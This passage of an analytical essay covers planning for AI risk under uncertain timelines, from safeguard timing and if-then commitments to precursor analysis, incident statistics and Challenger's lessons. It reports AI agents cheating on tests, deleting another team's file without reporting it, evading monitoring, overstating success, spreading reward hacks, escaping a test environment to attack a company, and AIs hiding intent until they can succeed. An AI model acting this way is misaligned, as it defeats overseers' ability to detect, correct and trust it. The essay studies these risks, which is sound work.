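Delay is also easier to defend if people might design the wrong safeguard today because they don't yet know what the AI will be like. Suppose a safeguard started in five years is sure to work, while one started now might be useless, and nobody would discover this until it was too late. Starting now is still better if the chance that the safeguard will be useless is below about 17 percent. If the wrong safeguard would double the harm, the limit is about 8 percent.

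| Forecast of arrival date | AI arrives first if work starts today | AI arrives first if work starts in five years | Starting today is better if the chance of uselessness is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median 20 years, spread 0.5 | 0.06% | 5.5% | 5% |
| Median 20 years, spread 1 | 5% | 21% | 17% |
| Median 20 years, spread 1.5 | 14% | 30% | 18% |
| Median 10 years, spread 1 | 18% | 46% | 34% |
| Median 50 years, spread 1 | 0.6% | 4% | 4% |

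In the first three rows, which have the same median, a less certain date makes it worthwhile to start early even with a riskier design. Uncertainty about what to build has the opposite effect. People who say "it's too uncertain to act" may mean either kind of uncertainty, and should say which.

The limits in the table assume that nobody can correct a mistake. If the government discovers in year five that its design is useless and starts again, it finishes in year nine, the same year as if it had waited, so the mistake costs only money. Even if such a false start is 50 percent likely, starting early leaves a 13 percent chance that the AI arrives first, compared with 21 percent for waiting. An early safeguard is therefore a much better choice if it has a review date and is easy to change or scrap.

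*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper about companies adopting AI, describes a middle course in which a company pays for a limited trial and commits to the full cost only if the trial goes well. In the safeguard example, if a cheap trial today cut the later building time from four years to two, the government could postpone the main work for five years with a 15 percent chance of being too late. The paper also repeats a warning from earlier research that delay preserves an option only if someone has a credible right to act later, limited losses in the meantime and a real decision to make. An official who promises to "revisit" AI safety without a date, a budget or legal powers meets none of these conditions.

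### Ord's advice to planners

In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord warns against two mistakes that he thinks are common among policymakers. One is to choose whichever credible date is most convenient, as the mayor does in his volcano example. The other, which isn't much better, is to choose the most likely date. When Ord wrote, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast gave a 28 percent chance that transformative AI would arrive in the current American presidential term, 35 percent for the next term, 13 percent for the one after that and 24 percent for later. On that forecast, a plan that works only if it arrives in the next term, the most likely one, would fail about two times in three.

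The other mistake is to wait until the uncertainty goes away. Ord thinks it probably won't until the events are upon us, when only the bluntest and least effective responses will be left. He may overstate this, since people learned a great deal in 2025 and 2026 about what AI can do. But some forecasts kept changing as the evidence came in, and a government that wanted them to settle before it acted would not have acted yet.

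Ord recommends hedging against early arrival, which means preparing for it more than its probability alone would justify, because people will be least prepared if AI comes soon. He gives this advice mainly to governments, academics and civil society. He thinks people who already work on AI risk hedge heavily, and some may have gone further and bet on early arrival. Such a bet could leave them badly placed in 2035, when there may be different leading companies, a much stronger Chinese chip industry and far more public anger about AI. Plans that depend on today's politicians and companies would then help little.

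He also defends slow projects, such as founding a research field, training students or building an organisation. He once thought there was too little time left to write another book about the dangers. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, including the time people need to read it. Ord puts the chance of arrival in that time at one in five, so the book keeps about 80 percent of the value it would have with no deadline.

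The discount grows for slower work. A lognormal distribution fitted to the earlier half of Ord's forecast gives a 43 percent chance of arrival within ten years, so a project that pays off in ten years keeps about 57 percent of its value. To be worth choosing, it would have to be about 1.75 times as good as the best quick project, compared with 1.25 times for the book. Someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance of arrival within five years should halve the book's value. Ord also acknowledges that immediate work is more valuable because few people work on AI safety now compared with the number who probably will later. He guesses that someone whose best project takes five to ten years should still choose it about half the time.

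### The case for concentrating on early arrival

A post in the newsletter Multiplier accepts Ord's wide range of dates but reaches a different conclusion, drawing on arguments by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. If AI comes late, many more people, including world leaders, will have worked on the problem, so each person's contribution will matter less. Early arrival is also easier to plan for, because we probably know which companies, countries and methods will be involved.

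The post's example is a student who could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make the student 40 percent more effective until the end of 2036. If the student plans around a single date at the end of 2033, studying and working come out equal, because seven years of ordinary work equal five years at 140 percent.

Greenblatt roughly estimates that 15 percent of the importance of decisions about AI falls before 2029, 45 percent from 2029 to 2036, and 40 percent later. On those figures, the student loses 15 points by studying and gains 18 (40 percent of 45), so getting the degree is slightly better. But the post then triples the weight of work before 2029 and cuts the weight of work after 2036 to a third. With those weights, the student loses 44 points and gains 17, and so should skip the degree.

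The tripling accounts for nearly all the difference. The degree becomes the worse choice if work before 2029 counts for more than 1.2 times as much as work in the following eight years. However, the author adapted the multipliers from a survey about a slightly different question and says they may be "totally wrong".

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It estimates that, if people avoid an AI takeover, the future would be 30 to 50 percent more valuable with automation in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because very early automation is more likely to leave a few people with extreme power. Cutting the chance of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

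Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately would manage this. Donors probably wouldn't, because they would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in so little time. Donors who wait can also build up their resources, which would grow to between two and six times their current size in eight years at the 10 to 25 percent annual growth that the effective altruism community has seen. These estimates come from a rough research note, and its comparison of value doesn't account for how likely each date is.

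So the case for concentrating on AI arriving early is strongest for people who already have the necessary skills. It's weaker for students and donors, and weaker still for governments, which can pay for urgent work and slow work at the same time. Some urgent work is also useful if AI arrives late, since it trains researchers who can move on to other problems.

### Acting before the evidence is in

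The 2026 International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes faster than researchers can gather evidence about its risks. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Britain's planning before COVID-19 is an example of preparing for the wrong kind of pandemic. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) recounts that pandemic influenza topped the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The planners were right to expect a pandemic, but they didn't anticipate a disease that people could spread without symptoms, and their preparations failed against COVID-19. American planners made a similar mistake when they chose 15 national scenarios in the mid-2000s. Twelve concerned terrorism, and the resulting list of needs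 still influenced policy long after the threats had changed.

Rules for AI could go wrong in the same way if legislators write them around today's models. But the pandemic supports broad preparation more than waiting. Britain also risks the opposite error of preparing too late, which is likely because its national security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. If a safeguard took four years to build, a government that followed this rule strictly would start at least two years too late.

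People who give early warnings can also lose credibility. Ord observes that forecasters may mean a named year as a median, but most listeners treat it as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. He expects such complaints in 2027, because many news outlets reported the *AI 2027* scenario as a firm prediction. Even accurate forecasters can face them. If Kokotajlo's probabilities were perfect, his most likely year, 2028, would still probably pass without the event, because he put most of the probability on later dates.

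### Commitments that depend on capabilities

A government or company can avoid naming a year by making an if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated precaution once AI reaches a stated capability. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes the versions that leading developers use: Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" risk thresholds, and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. Under each, safeguards become stricter as models become more dangerous. People who disagree about when AI will reach a capability can still agree on such a plan, and if it never does, they may never have to pay for the most expensive precautions.

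The trigger for an if-then commitment has to come early enough for people to complete the response before the danger arrives. Suppose AI becomes dangerous when it can do tasks that take a skilled person a year, or about 2,000 working hours. Suppose also that the length of task it can manage doubles every four months, as the AI Futures Project estimated in April 2026. A safeguard that takes one year to build then needs a trigger three doublings earlier, at 250 hours. A two-year safeguard needs one at about 31 hours, and a four-year safeguard needs one at half an hour, which AI passed before this year. If-then commitments therefore suit precautions that people can adopt quickly or have already built. For slow precautions, the trigger may already have passed, in which case following the commitment would mean starting now.

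Developers also have reasons to weaken their promises. According to Mengesha and colleagues, thresholds differ substantially between companies, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. Anthropic's February 2026 policy makes any slowdown depend on rivals taking measures that Anthropic can verify. That may be sensible for a company that fears losing its lead to a less careful rival, but if every company waits for the others, none will slow down.

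Uncertainty about where the danger begins makes cooperation even harder. In experiments Mengesha cites, players had to pay jointly to avoid a catastrophe, and they stopped cooperating when they didn't know how much was enough, even though they understood the stakes. A badly placed trigger can also do damage. False alarms make people trust the system less and push for weaker standards, while a trigger set too high lets harm build up unnoticed.

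Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI developers, cloud companies and government agencies would state in advance how they would respond to particular scenarios. Some might also put up a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. Each participant would know what the others had promised, and the bond would make backing out more expensive, though the registry wouldn't establish where the danger begins.

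### Preparing for a crisis of unknown date

Governments can also start their planning with what they would need to do in an emergency. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased AI model that copies itself to rented computers. Officials can work out who would notice, which agency would take charge and who could legally order the computers switched off, without estimating how likely the event is or when it might happen.

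The researchers listed 65 capabilities that governments might need across four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. So far they have rated 13. They judged that governments generally couldn't improvise 12 of these in time, and that some loss-of-control scenarios would require 12 at once. The team made the ratings itself, with at most two for each capability, and treats the results as provisional. The results are still a useful warning about laws that require companies to report serious AI incidents, such as those now in force in the European Union and California, because a report does little good if the agency that receives it can't investigate or contain the problem.

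The team also compared several rules for deciding what to prepare first. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. The ability to contain AI systems already in use ranked first under a rule that counted only measures strong enough to change the course of a crisis. Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments take two inexpensive steps before any crisis. A government should decide which institution would lead the response to each kind of emergency, and check that it has working contacts with the AI companies, their suppliers and allied regulators whose help it would need.

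## What small failures can say about large ones

A plan that waits for a trigger works only if somebody recognises the trigger. Some of the evidence will be test scores, but much of it will be small failures, such as an AI agent cheating on a task or deleting files it should have left alone. Safety engineers call a small failure or near miss a precursor if it shares part of its causal path with a larger accident. The wet patch at the foot of the earth dam is a precursor, because water seeping through an embankment can carry soil away until the embankment collapses. A broken window in the dam keeper's hut may be recorded in the same logbook, but it isn't a precursor. People who work on AI risk also use the term "warning shots" for limited AI failures that could alert people to a larger danger while they can still respond.

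To reason from a small failure to a large one, an analyst has to find the mechanism behind the small one, identify the barriers that kept it small, estimate how likely those barriers were to fail, and then revise the overall risk estimate. American nuclear regulators have done most of this since 1979.

### Grading near misses at nuclear plants

In March 1975 an engineer at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to cables while checking for air leaks with a candle. One reactor lost all its emergency core cooling systems, but operators shut it down by hand and saved the core by cooling it with pumps meant for other jobs. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's programme for grading such events puts the chance of core damage, given what the fire destroyed, at 40 percent (*Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description*, 2024).

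An expert committee had called for this kind of analysis in 1978. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the NRC set up the programme the following summer, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. That accident had a precursor eighteen months earlier, when a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant of similar design in Ohio. The same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the core melted.

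Plants have to report certain faults and shutdowns to the NRC, and reviewers screen out about 85 percent of the reports. For the rest, an analyst may use a computer model of the plant that combines the probabilities of failures and errors, as the Reactor Safety Study did. The analyst marks whatever failed as failed, leaves everything else at its usual probability, and recalculates the chance of core damage. If equipment was out of order but nothing else happened, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted.

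The seriousness of a small failure depends on which barriers remain. Suppose a nuclear plant loses its outside power supply and has two emergency generators, each with an independent one in 100 chance of failing. The chance of losing both is one in 10,000. If one generator is already out for maintenance, the chance of having neither is one in 100, so the same power cut is a hundred times more serious. NRC analysts therefore check whether other equipment was out of order at the same time. They also estimate whether staff could have repaired the fault before it did any damage, though a timely repair can depend partly on luck. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* describes an incident that ended well partly because a warehouse happened to have the right spare parts, although no rule required it to stock them.

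An event generally counts as a precursor if the chance of core damage was at least one in a million. It is "important" at one in 10,000 and "significant" at one in 1,000, and the NRC reports significant precursors to Congress. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) covers 165 reports, of which 24 needed further analysis and nine described precursors. An inspection revealed a tenth, for which the plant had filed no report. Over the ten years to 2024 the NRC found 74 precursors. Two of them, about 3 percent, accounted for about 65 percent of the total risk, so a simple count of incidents would have greatly understated their importance.

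The accident record also provides a rough check on the grades. The NRC lists 29 significant precursors from 1974 to 1979, and their probabilities add up to about 0.95, so the grades imply about one damaged core in those six years. There was one, at Three Mile Island, which isn't on the list because it was an actual accident. One accident is a weak test, since it would have been unsurprising even if the true expected number had been a third as large or three times as large, but the grades are at least not wildly wrong.

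AI developers have no such model. They can often work out what an agent did and which safeguard stopped it, but they still have to use judgement to estimate the chance that a small failure could have become a catastrophe. Analysts should show how much their conclusions depend on that judgement.

### Heinrich's triangle

Many workplace safety programmes have relied on the simpler idea that preventing small accidents will prevent serious ones. Managers drew this conclusion from the work of Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company and proposed in 1931 that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. They pictured these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top. In 1969 Frank Bird, also from the insurance business, analysed more than 1.7 million accident reports and got different numbers but a similar shape.

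Critics point out that Heinrich's records have not survived, so nobody can check his ratio. Their more important objection is that small and large accidents often have different causes. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers after a tower was overfilled with flammable liquid. Gloves and handrails prevent cuts and falls, but not accidents like this. The refinery's injury rate had been improving, and an independent panel later found that BP had mistaken this for evidence that its industrial processes were safe.

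The triangle does work for accidents that share a mechanism. Falls from ladders cause bruises, broken bones and deaths, so a factory with fewer falls will probably have fewer deaths from falling. But the ratio is useful only after someone has shown that the small and large accidents have the same cause.

Reported AI failures form a similar triangle. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 public reports from users whose AI agents misbehaved. An AI classifier rated 40.7 percent of the incidents negligible, 38.1 percent minor, 17.1 percent significant and 3.4 percent severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than a trivial error. Even exact proportions couldn't be used to estimate how often an AI will cause a catastrophe, because an agent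 that carelessly wipes a folder may have little in common with one that evades its overseers, and fixing the first problem might not affect the second.

### Updating on an incident

A planner might think there is a 10 percent chance that very capable future systems will share a particular failure mechanism with today's systems, such as a tendency to switch off monitoring that gets in the way of a task. The planner might also put the probability of a certain kind of incident this year at 60 percent if the mechanism is shared and 20 percent if it isn't, since a similar incident could still happen for a more ordinary reason.

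In 1,000 imaginary versions of the year, strong systems share the mechanism in 100, and 60 of those have an incident. Of the other 900, 180 have an incident. That makes 240 years with an incident, and strong systems share the mechanism in 60 of them, or 25 percent. So if an incident happens, the planner's belief that strong systems share the mechanism should rise from 10 to 25 percent.

If no incident happens, the planner is in one of the other 760 years. Strong systems share the mechanism in 40 of those, so the planner's belief that they share it should fall to about 5 percent. Anyone who would be more worried after an incident has to be somewhat less worried after a year without one, provided people were looking for incidents.

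The likelihood ratio, which is 3 here (60 divided by 20), determines how far the belief moves. Even a frightening incident would leave the planner at 10 percent if it was 60 percent likely in either case. A second, independent incident with the same ratio of 3 would raise the belief from 25 to 50 percent, but another report of the same bug in the same model would hardly change it.

The planner still has to convert the belief about mechanisms into a probability of catastrophe. If the planner thinks the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent when strong systems share the mechanism and 1 percent when they don't, the overall risk starts at 1.7 percent. It rises to about 2.8 percent after the incident and falls to 1.4 percent after a quiet year. The incident more than doubles the probability that strong systems share the mechanism but raises the overall risk by only about 1 percentage point, which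 may still be enough to justify an expensive precaution.

The 60 and the 20 are judgements too, though experiments can inform them. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained a model to cheat on tasks where cheating did only minor harm, and it then cheated much more on tasks where the harm was serious. This is good evidence that one mechanism can operate at several levels of harm within the same model, but weaker evidence that a much more capable model with different training would have the same mechanism.

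### When nobody is looking

A year without a reported incident is reassuring only if people would have noticed one. If they notice half of all incidents, the chance of a report is 30 percent if strong systems share the mechanism and 10 percent if they don't. A report still raises the planner's belief from 10 percent to 25 percent, but a year without one now lowers it only to 8 percent. If people notice one incident in ten, a year without a report lowers the belief only to 9.6 percent.

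How often people find small failures can depend greatly on how hard they look. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes tests of 22 AI models on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Earlier audits had found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs and in 3.4 percent of successful attempts. Kouremetis's team examined each of 1,518 attempts and found cheating, such as looking up published solutions, in 37.1 percent of the successes under ordinary instructions. Some of that gap may come from differences in the models and test conditions, but a planner who had relied on the earlier audits would have thought the problem minor. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the cheating rates it measures as lower bounds, because its AI monitor may miss some cases.

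The planner learns less from incident reports, or from their absence, if the mechanism itself makes incidents harder to see. Suppose systems that share it tend to hide what they have done, so that people notice only a third of their incidents but every incident with a more ordinary cause. The chance of a report is then 20 percent either way (a third of 60 percent, or all of 20 percent), and the planner would learn nothing from a report or from a year without one. The remedy is better detection, such as examining a random sample of an agent's actions in full.

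### What clean tests prove

Developers also test their models before release, and they may find no failures. If each trial independently has a chance *p* of failing, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After 10,000 clean trials, *p* could still be as high as 0.03 percent, because a model with that failure rate would pass all 10,000 about one time in twenty. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, the highest plausible failure rate, at 95 percent confidence, is roughly three divided by the number of clean trials.

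The upper limit of 0.03 percent would mean 300,000 failures in a billion uses, but the true number could be zero. Laplace's rule of succession gives the next trial a one in 10,002 chance of failing, which implies about 100,000 failures. A developer relying only on clean trials would need three billion of them to show that a model fails less than once in a billion uses.

A serious failure could therefore be almost certain to happen in use even if testing is very unlikely to reveal it. If a model fails once in ten million uses, 10,000 trials have a one in 1,000 chance of finding the failure, but a billion uses will produce about 100 failures. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. If customers give the model tasks that no tester thought of, or attackers search for weaknesses, even the limit of 300,000 failures may be too low.

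### Forecasting failures too rare to test

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to learn more from a test with no failures. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that it refused once might still get a harmful answer on one attempt in 10,000. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, call this chance the query's elicitation probability. They measure it by asking the same query many times or, with less computation, by calculating the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.

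Two models that both refused every test query can then look very different, because one may never have come close to complying while the other came close on a few queries. Risk tends to be concentrated in the queries most likely to elicit a harmful response, and a larger number of users will send some that are even more likely to elicit one. To estimate how much more likely, Jones and colleagues use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river records.

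The method takes the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and fits a line through them on a suitable scale. Let Q(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. If the extremes follow a pattern called the Gumbel distribution, then

−ln Q(*n*) = *c* × *n*^(−*k*)

where the test results determine the constants *c* and *k*. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the left-hand side by the same factor.

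Suppose that the most dangerous query in 100 has a one in a million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. These odds are one in 10^6 and one in 10^4, so the tenfold increase in queries reduces the exponent by a third. If this pattern continues, the next two exponents are about 2.7 and 1.8. The most dangerous of 10,000 queries should then work about one time in 460, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about one time in 60. A user who repeated that last query a hundred times would probably get a harmful answer, although no query in the original test had produced one.

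Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models from 2024, using queries seeking information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From tests with 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time in the setting that went from 900 queries to 90,000. Some forecasts missed by much more, and the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the transformed results instead of a line to the top ten, did worse. Underestimates would leave a developer falsely confident, and the simpler method underestimated the danger 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the extreme-value method.

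They also used multiple-choice questions to test whether a model would choose actions such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown, giving it up to 100,000 different sets of background instructions. When no instructions in the small test had made the model favour the bad choice, forecasts of its highest probability of making that choice were off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the simpler method. That is a modest improvement, and a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does when free to act.

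Small chances can also add up even when no single query is especially dangerous. If 500,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, at least one almost certainly will.

The paper's largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test, but going from 10,000 trials to a billion uses would mean covering 100,000 times as many. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far, but they haven't checked because it would be far too expensive. They also assume that real queries come from the same mix as the test queries, and attackers who adapt to a model will break that assumption. The method works best when a model already has a fault and shows faint signs of it. It cannot forecast what a later model will do with abilities that this one lacks.

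### What a cheating rate measures

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests. One test measures the share of runs in which an AI agent cheats on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared storage area. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

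| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. Faisal reports a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, so a difference of a few points between two models may be luck. But the difference between 4 and 63 percent is too large to be luck, and a company choosing an agent to work unsupervised has good reason to care about it.

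Cawley (2026) reported the results under the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. The headline is reasonable about the mechanism, since training a model to cheat in small matters can make it cheat in large ones. But a cheating rate is not a probability of disaster, so Gemini 3.8 Flash is not 80 times as likely as GPT-6.2 Astra to cause one just because it cheats 80 times as often. A model that cheats constantly may be too weak to do serious harm, while a strong model may need only one opportunity. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a similar warning from AISI that the harm could grow with models' abilities even if the cheating rate stays the same.

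The amount of use also matters, because an agent that cheated on 0.8 percent of a billion tasks would cheat eight million times. But the rate in ordinary use may differ from the rate in scenarios that testers designed to tempt an agent. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, looked at 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2 percent of them, and of overstating success in about the same share.

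The rate at which single agents fail may also be a poor guide to how often agents fail in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents, many of which could see their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat succeed. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. A developer who measured only the 2 percent rate would greatly underestimate cheating in a large team where one member had found a way to cheat.

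Gray Swan's rates are most useful for comparing models and for checking whether a developer's fixes work. To draw any conclusion about catastrophe, a planner would also need to know what the cheating could have led to, which safeguards were in place, and whether a more capable model would get past them.

### When small failures mislead

Sometimes the large failure works differently from the small ones. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that any AI disaster people survive will almost necessarily come from a fairly weak system. For example, a terrorist might use AI to make a biological weapon, and AI companies could then say that the real danger is misuse and that they must hurry to build better AI for defence. People would learn something true about terrorists but little about an AI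 that pursues its own goals.

AI's abilities may also jump between the small failure and the large one. In the essay's example, an ape a tenth of the way to becoming human does not get a tenth of the way to the moon. Harm need not grow in proportion to ability, and an AI that fails to escape nine times because it lacks one skill may succeed once it gains that skill. Its failed attempts are then strong evidence of what it will try to do, but they don't help much in estimating how soon it might succeed.

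A repair can remove a symptom without fixing its cause. NASA's engineers traced the 1967 fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 to a probable electrical fault, found that the pure oxygen in the cabin had made the fire far worse, and changed the spacecraft. By contrast, the essay argues that when an AI misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside. Kouremetis saw something similar when his team gave models increasingly severe warnings not to cheat. The share of attempts in which models cheated fell from 33 percent to 8.5 percent, but some of the cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's computers. The warnings made four models cheat more often. Vaid found that labelling a cheat "rejected" did little to stop other agents from copying it.

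The most troubling possibility is an AI that behaves well until it can succeed in causing a catastrophe. If it understands that people would retrain it after a failed attempt, it has a reason to wait, and its overseers should then expect a clean record. Rogero (2026) argues in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that more capable models already cheat in more sophisticated ways. This suggests that the failures people catch are less and less representative of all failures, though it isn't evidence that the models are waiting for anything.

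Fixing visible failures can make progress look better than it is when other dangerous tendencies stay hidden. For example, a developer's models might have 100 dangerous tendencies, 95 of them clumsy enough to cause visible incidents and five that stay hidden until the model could succeed. If the developer removes nine-tenths of the clumsy ones, incidents fall by about 90 percent, but all five hidden tendencies remain. They now make up about a third of the total, up from a twentieth.

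### Whether clumsy failures will come first

Some writers conclude that no useful warning will come. They think the range of ability in which an AI could frighten people but not yet defeat them is narrow, and that a system in that range would realise it could not yet win and would wait.

Many people who study AI risk think the range is wider than that, because AI's abilities are uneven. A system can be very good at programming but bad at judging whether its plan will work, so it may overestimate itself or overlook something as basic as where its own computers are. The range is wide for people too, since many criminals are dangerous enough to kill but have no prospect of taking over a country. An AI that expects its developer to replace it within months also has less reason to wait. Its successor may have different goals, so the current AI may prefer a poor chance now to none later. Some systems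 may also care only about the task in front of them, and so have no reason to wait.

Experience so far supports this reply. Agents cheat in ways that auditors can find, and in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another company, leaving a trail of messages. Planners can therefore expect more clumsy failures, and should treat a long period without any detected failures in capable systems as a reason to check the monitoring.

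Yudkowsky and Soares say on their website that clearer warnings may come, but they are more confident that the system that finally succeeds will not provide one. Both sides can be right if different systems fail in different ways, with hasty ones causing incidents for years while a patient one causes none. Whether the earlier incidents are useful depends on how the systems got their goals. If the hasty and patient systems got them from the same kind of training, developers could learn from the hasty ones how to fix both.

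### Seven indicators and five levels

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for attacks. Analysts decide in advance which behaviours would signal danger ("indicators"), then record documented cases of them ("indications"). The seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal in a new situation, and gradual drift away from good behaviour. The report uses five warning levels above a baseline of zero.

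| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | Normal operation, with no indicators anywhere |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in products, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in products, with a consistent pattern across different uses |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
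| 5 | Controls have broken down, corrections don't work, and harm is large and hard to contain |

The institute reports that all seven indicators have already appeared somewhere in experiments, research or products, so the world has left Level 0. With a shared scale, a government can decide what it will do at each level before anyone is under pressure to play an incident down. The scale also suits if-then commitments, which otherwise depend mostly on test scores.

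The levels are hard to apply. It is unclear whether a case must meet every condition listed for Level 4 or just one. The July attack could be read as Level 4, because the agents combined several indicators and did real harm outside the company, or as Level 1, because they were taking part in a test.

The scale also depends mainly on how often and how widely people have seen bad behaviour. The institute thinks loss of control is most likely to emerge gradually, in which case the levels should rise early enough to give warning. But an AI that waited until it could succeed might take the world straight to Level 5 from whatever level earlier, clumsier AIs had reached. The NRC's grades don't have this weakness, because a single event can rank as significant even if nothing like it has happened before. Analysts could give each AI incident a second grade for how likely it would have been to become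 uncontrollable if one more safeguard had failed or the model had been somewhat more capable.

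## How warnings have been read and acted on

Working out what a small failure could have led to helps only if somebody acts on the answer. The people who launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 had years of warnings about the part that destroyed it, and five engineers spent hours the day before arguing against the launch.

### The O-rings on *Challenger*

The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the burning gas inside. The rings were not designed to withstand burning, but from the second flight onwards engineers kept finding rings damaged by hot gas. Price recounts that Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, the company that supplied the rings, warned his managers of "a catastrophe of the highest order" in a memo six months before the accident.

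The forecast for the Challenger launch was below freezing. Boisjoly and four colleagues said the cold made launching too dangerous, and Thiokol's managers at first agreed and recommended a delay. On a conference call, one NASA official said the recommendation appalled him, and another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. The managers then overruled their engineers. A seal failed in the cold, and all seven crew members died.

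The engineers had better evidence than they could show the night before the Challenger launch. People on the call that night looked only at the earlier flights with damaged O-rings and saw no clear pattern, because some of the damage had happened in warm weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also looked at the flights without damage, using figures NASA had before the launch. All four flights with joints at 17°C or colder had damaged rings, compared with three of the twenty at 19°C or warmer.

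Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the *Challenger* disaster, found that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100 launches, while its managers put it at one in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could expect to lose one shuttle in about 270 years of daily launches. The 24 safe flights before the disaster were weak evidence for either estimate over the other, because there was a 79 percent chance of such a record even if the engineers were right. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68.

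In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the American sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected the usual explanation that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. She found that engineers and managers had mostly followed NASA's own rules. Each time they discovered damage to a booster seal, they analysed it, concluded that the seal still had some margin of safety, and recorded the damage as an acceptable risk. They then judged the next case against the damage they had already accepted, although the original design allowed none. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

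Feynman described how NASA officials interpreted damage to the space shuttle's O-rings. Hot gas had eroded one ring to a third of the depth at which a ring failed in tests, and officials called this a safety factor of three. But an engineer who finds that ordinary traffic has cracked a bridge's beam a third of the way through doesn't conclude that the bridge is three times as strong as it needs to be.

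If Vaughan is right, NASA needed somebody outside the team to keep comparing each event with the original requirement, and replacing reckless managers would not have been enough. NASA did learn about the seals, grounding the shuttles for more than two and a half years and redesigning the joint, which never destroyed another shuttle. But over the following years it got used to foam breaking off the fuel tank, and in 2003 a piece fatally damaged the shuttle *Columbia*.

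### Experiments on near misses

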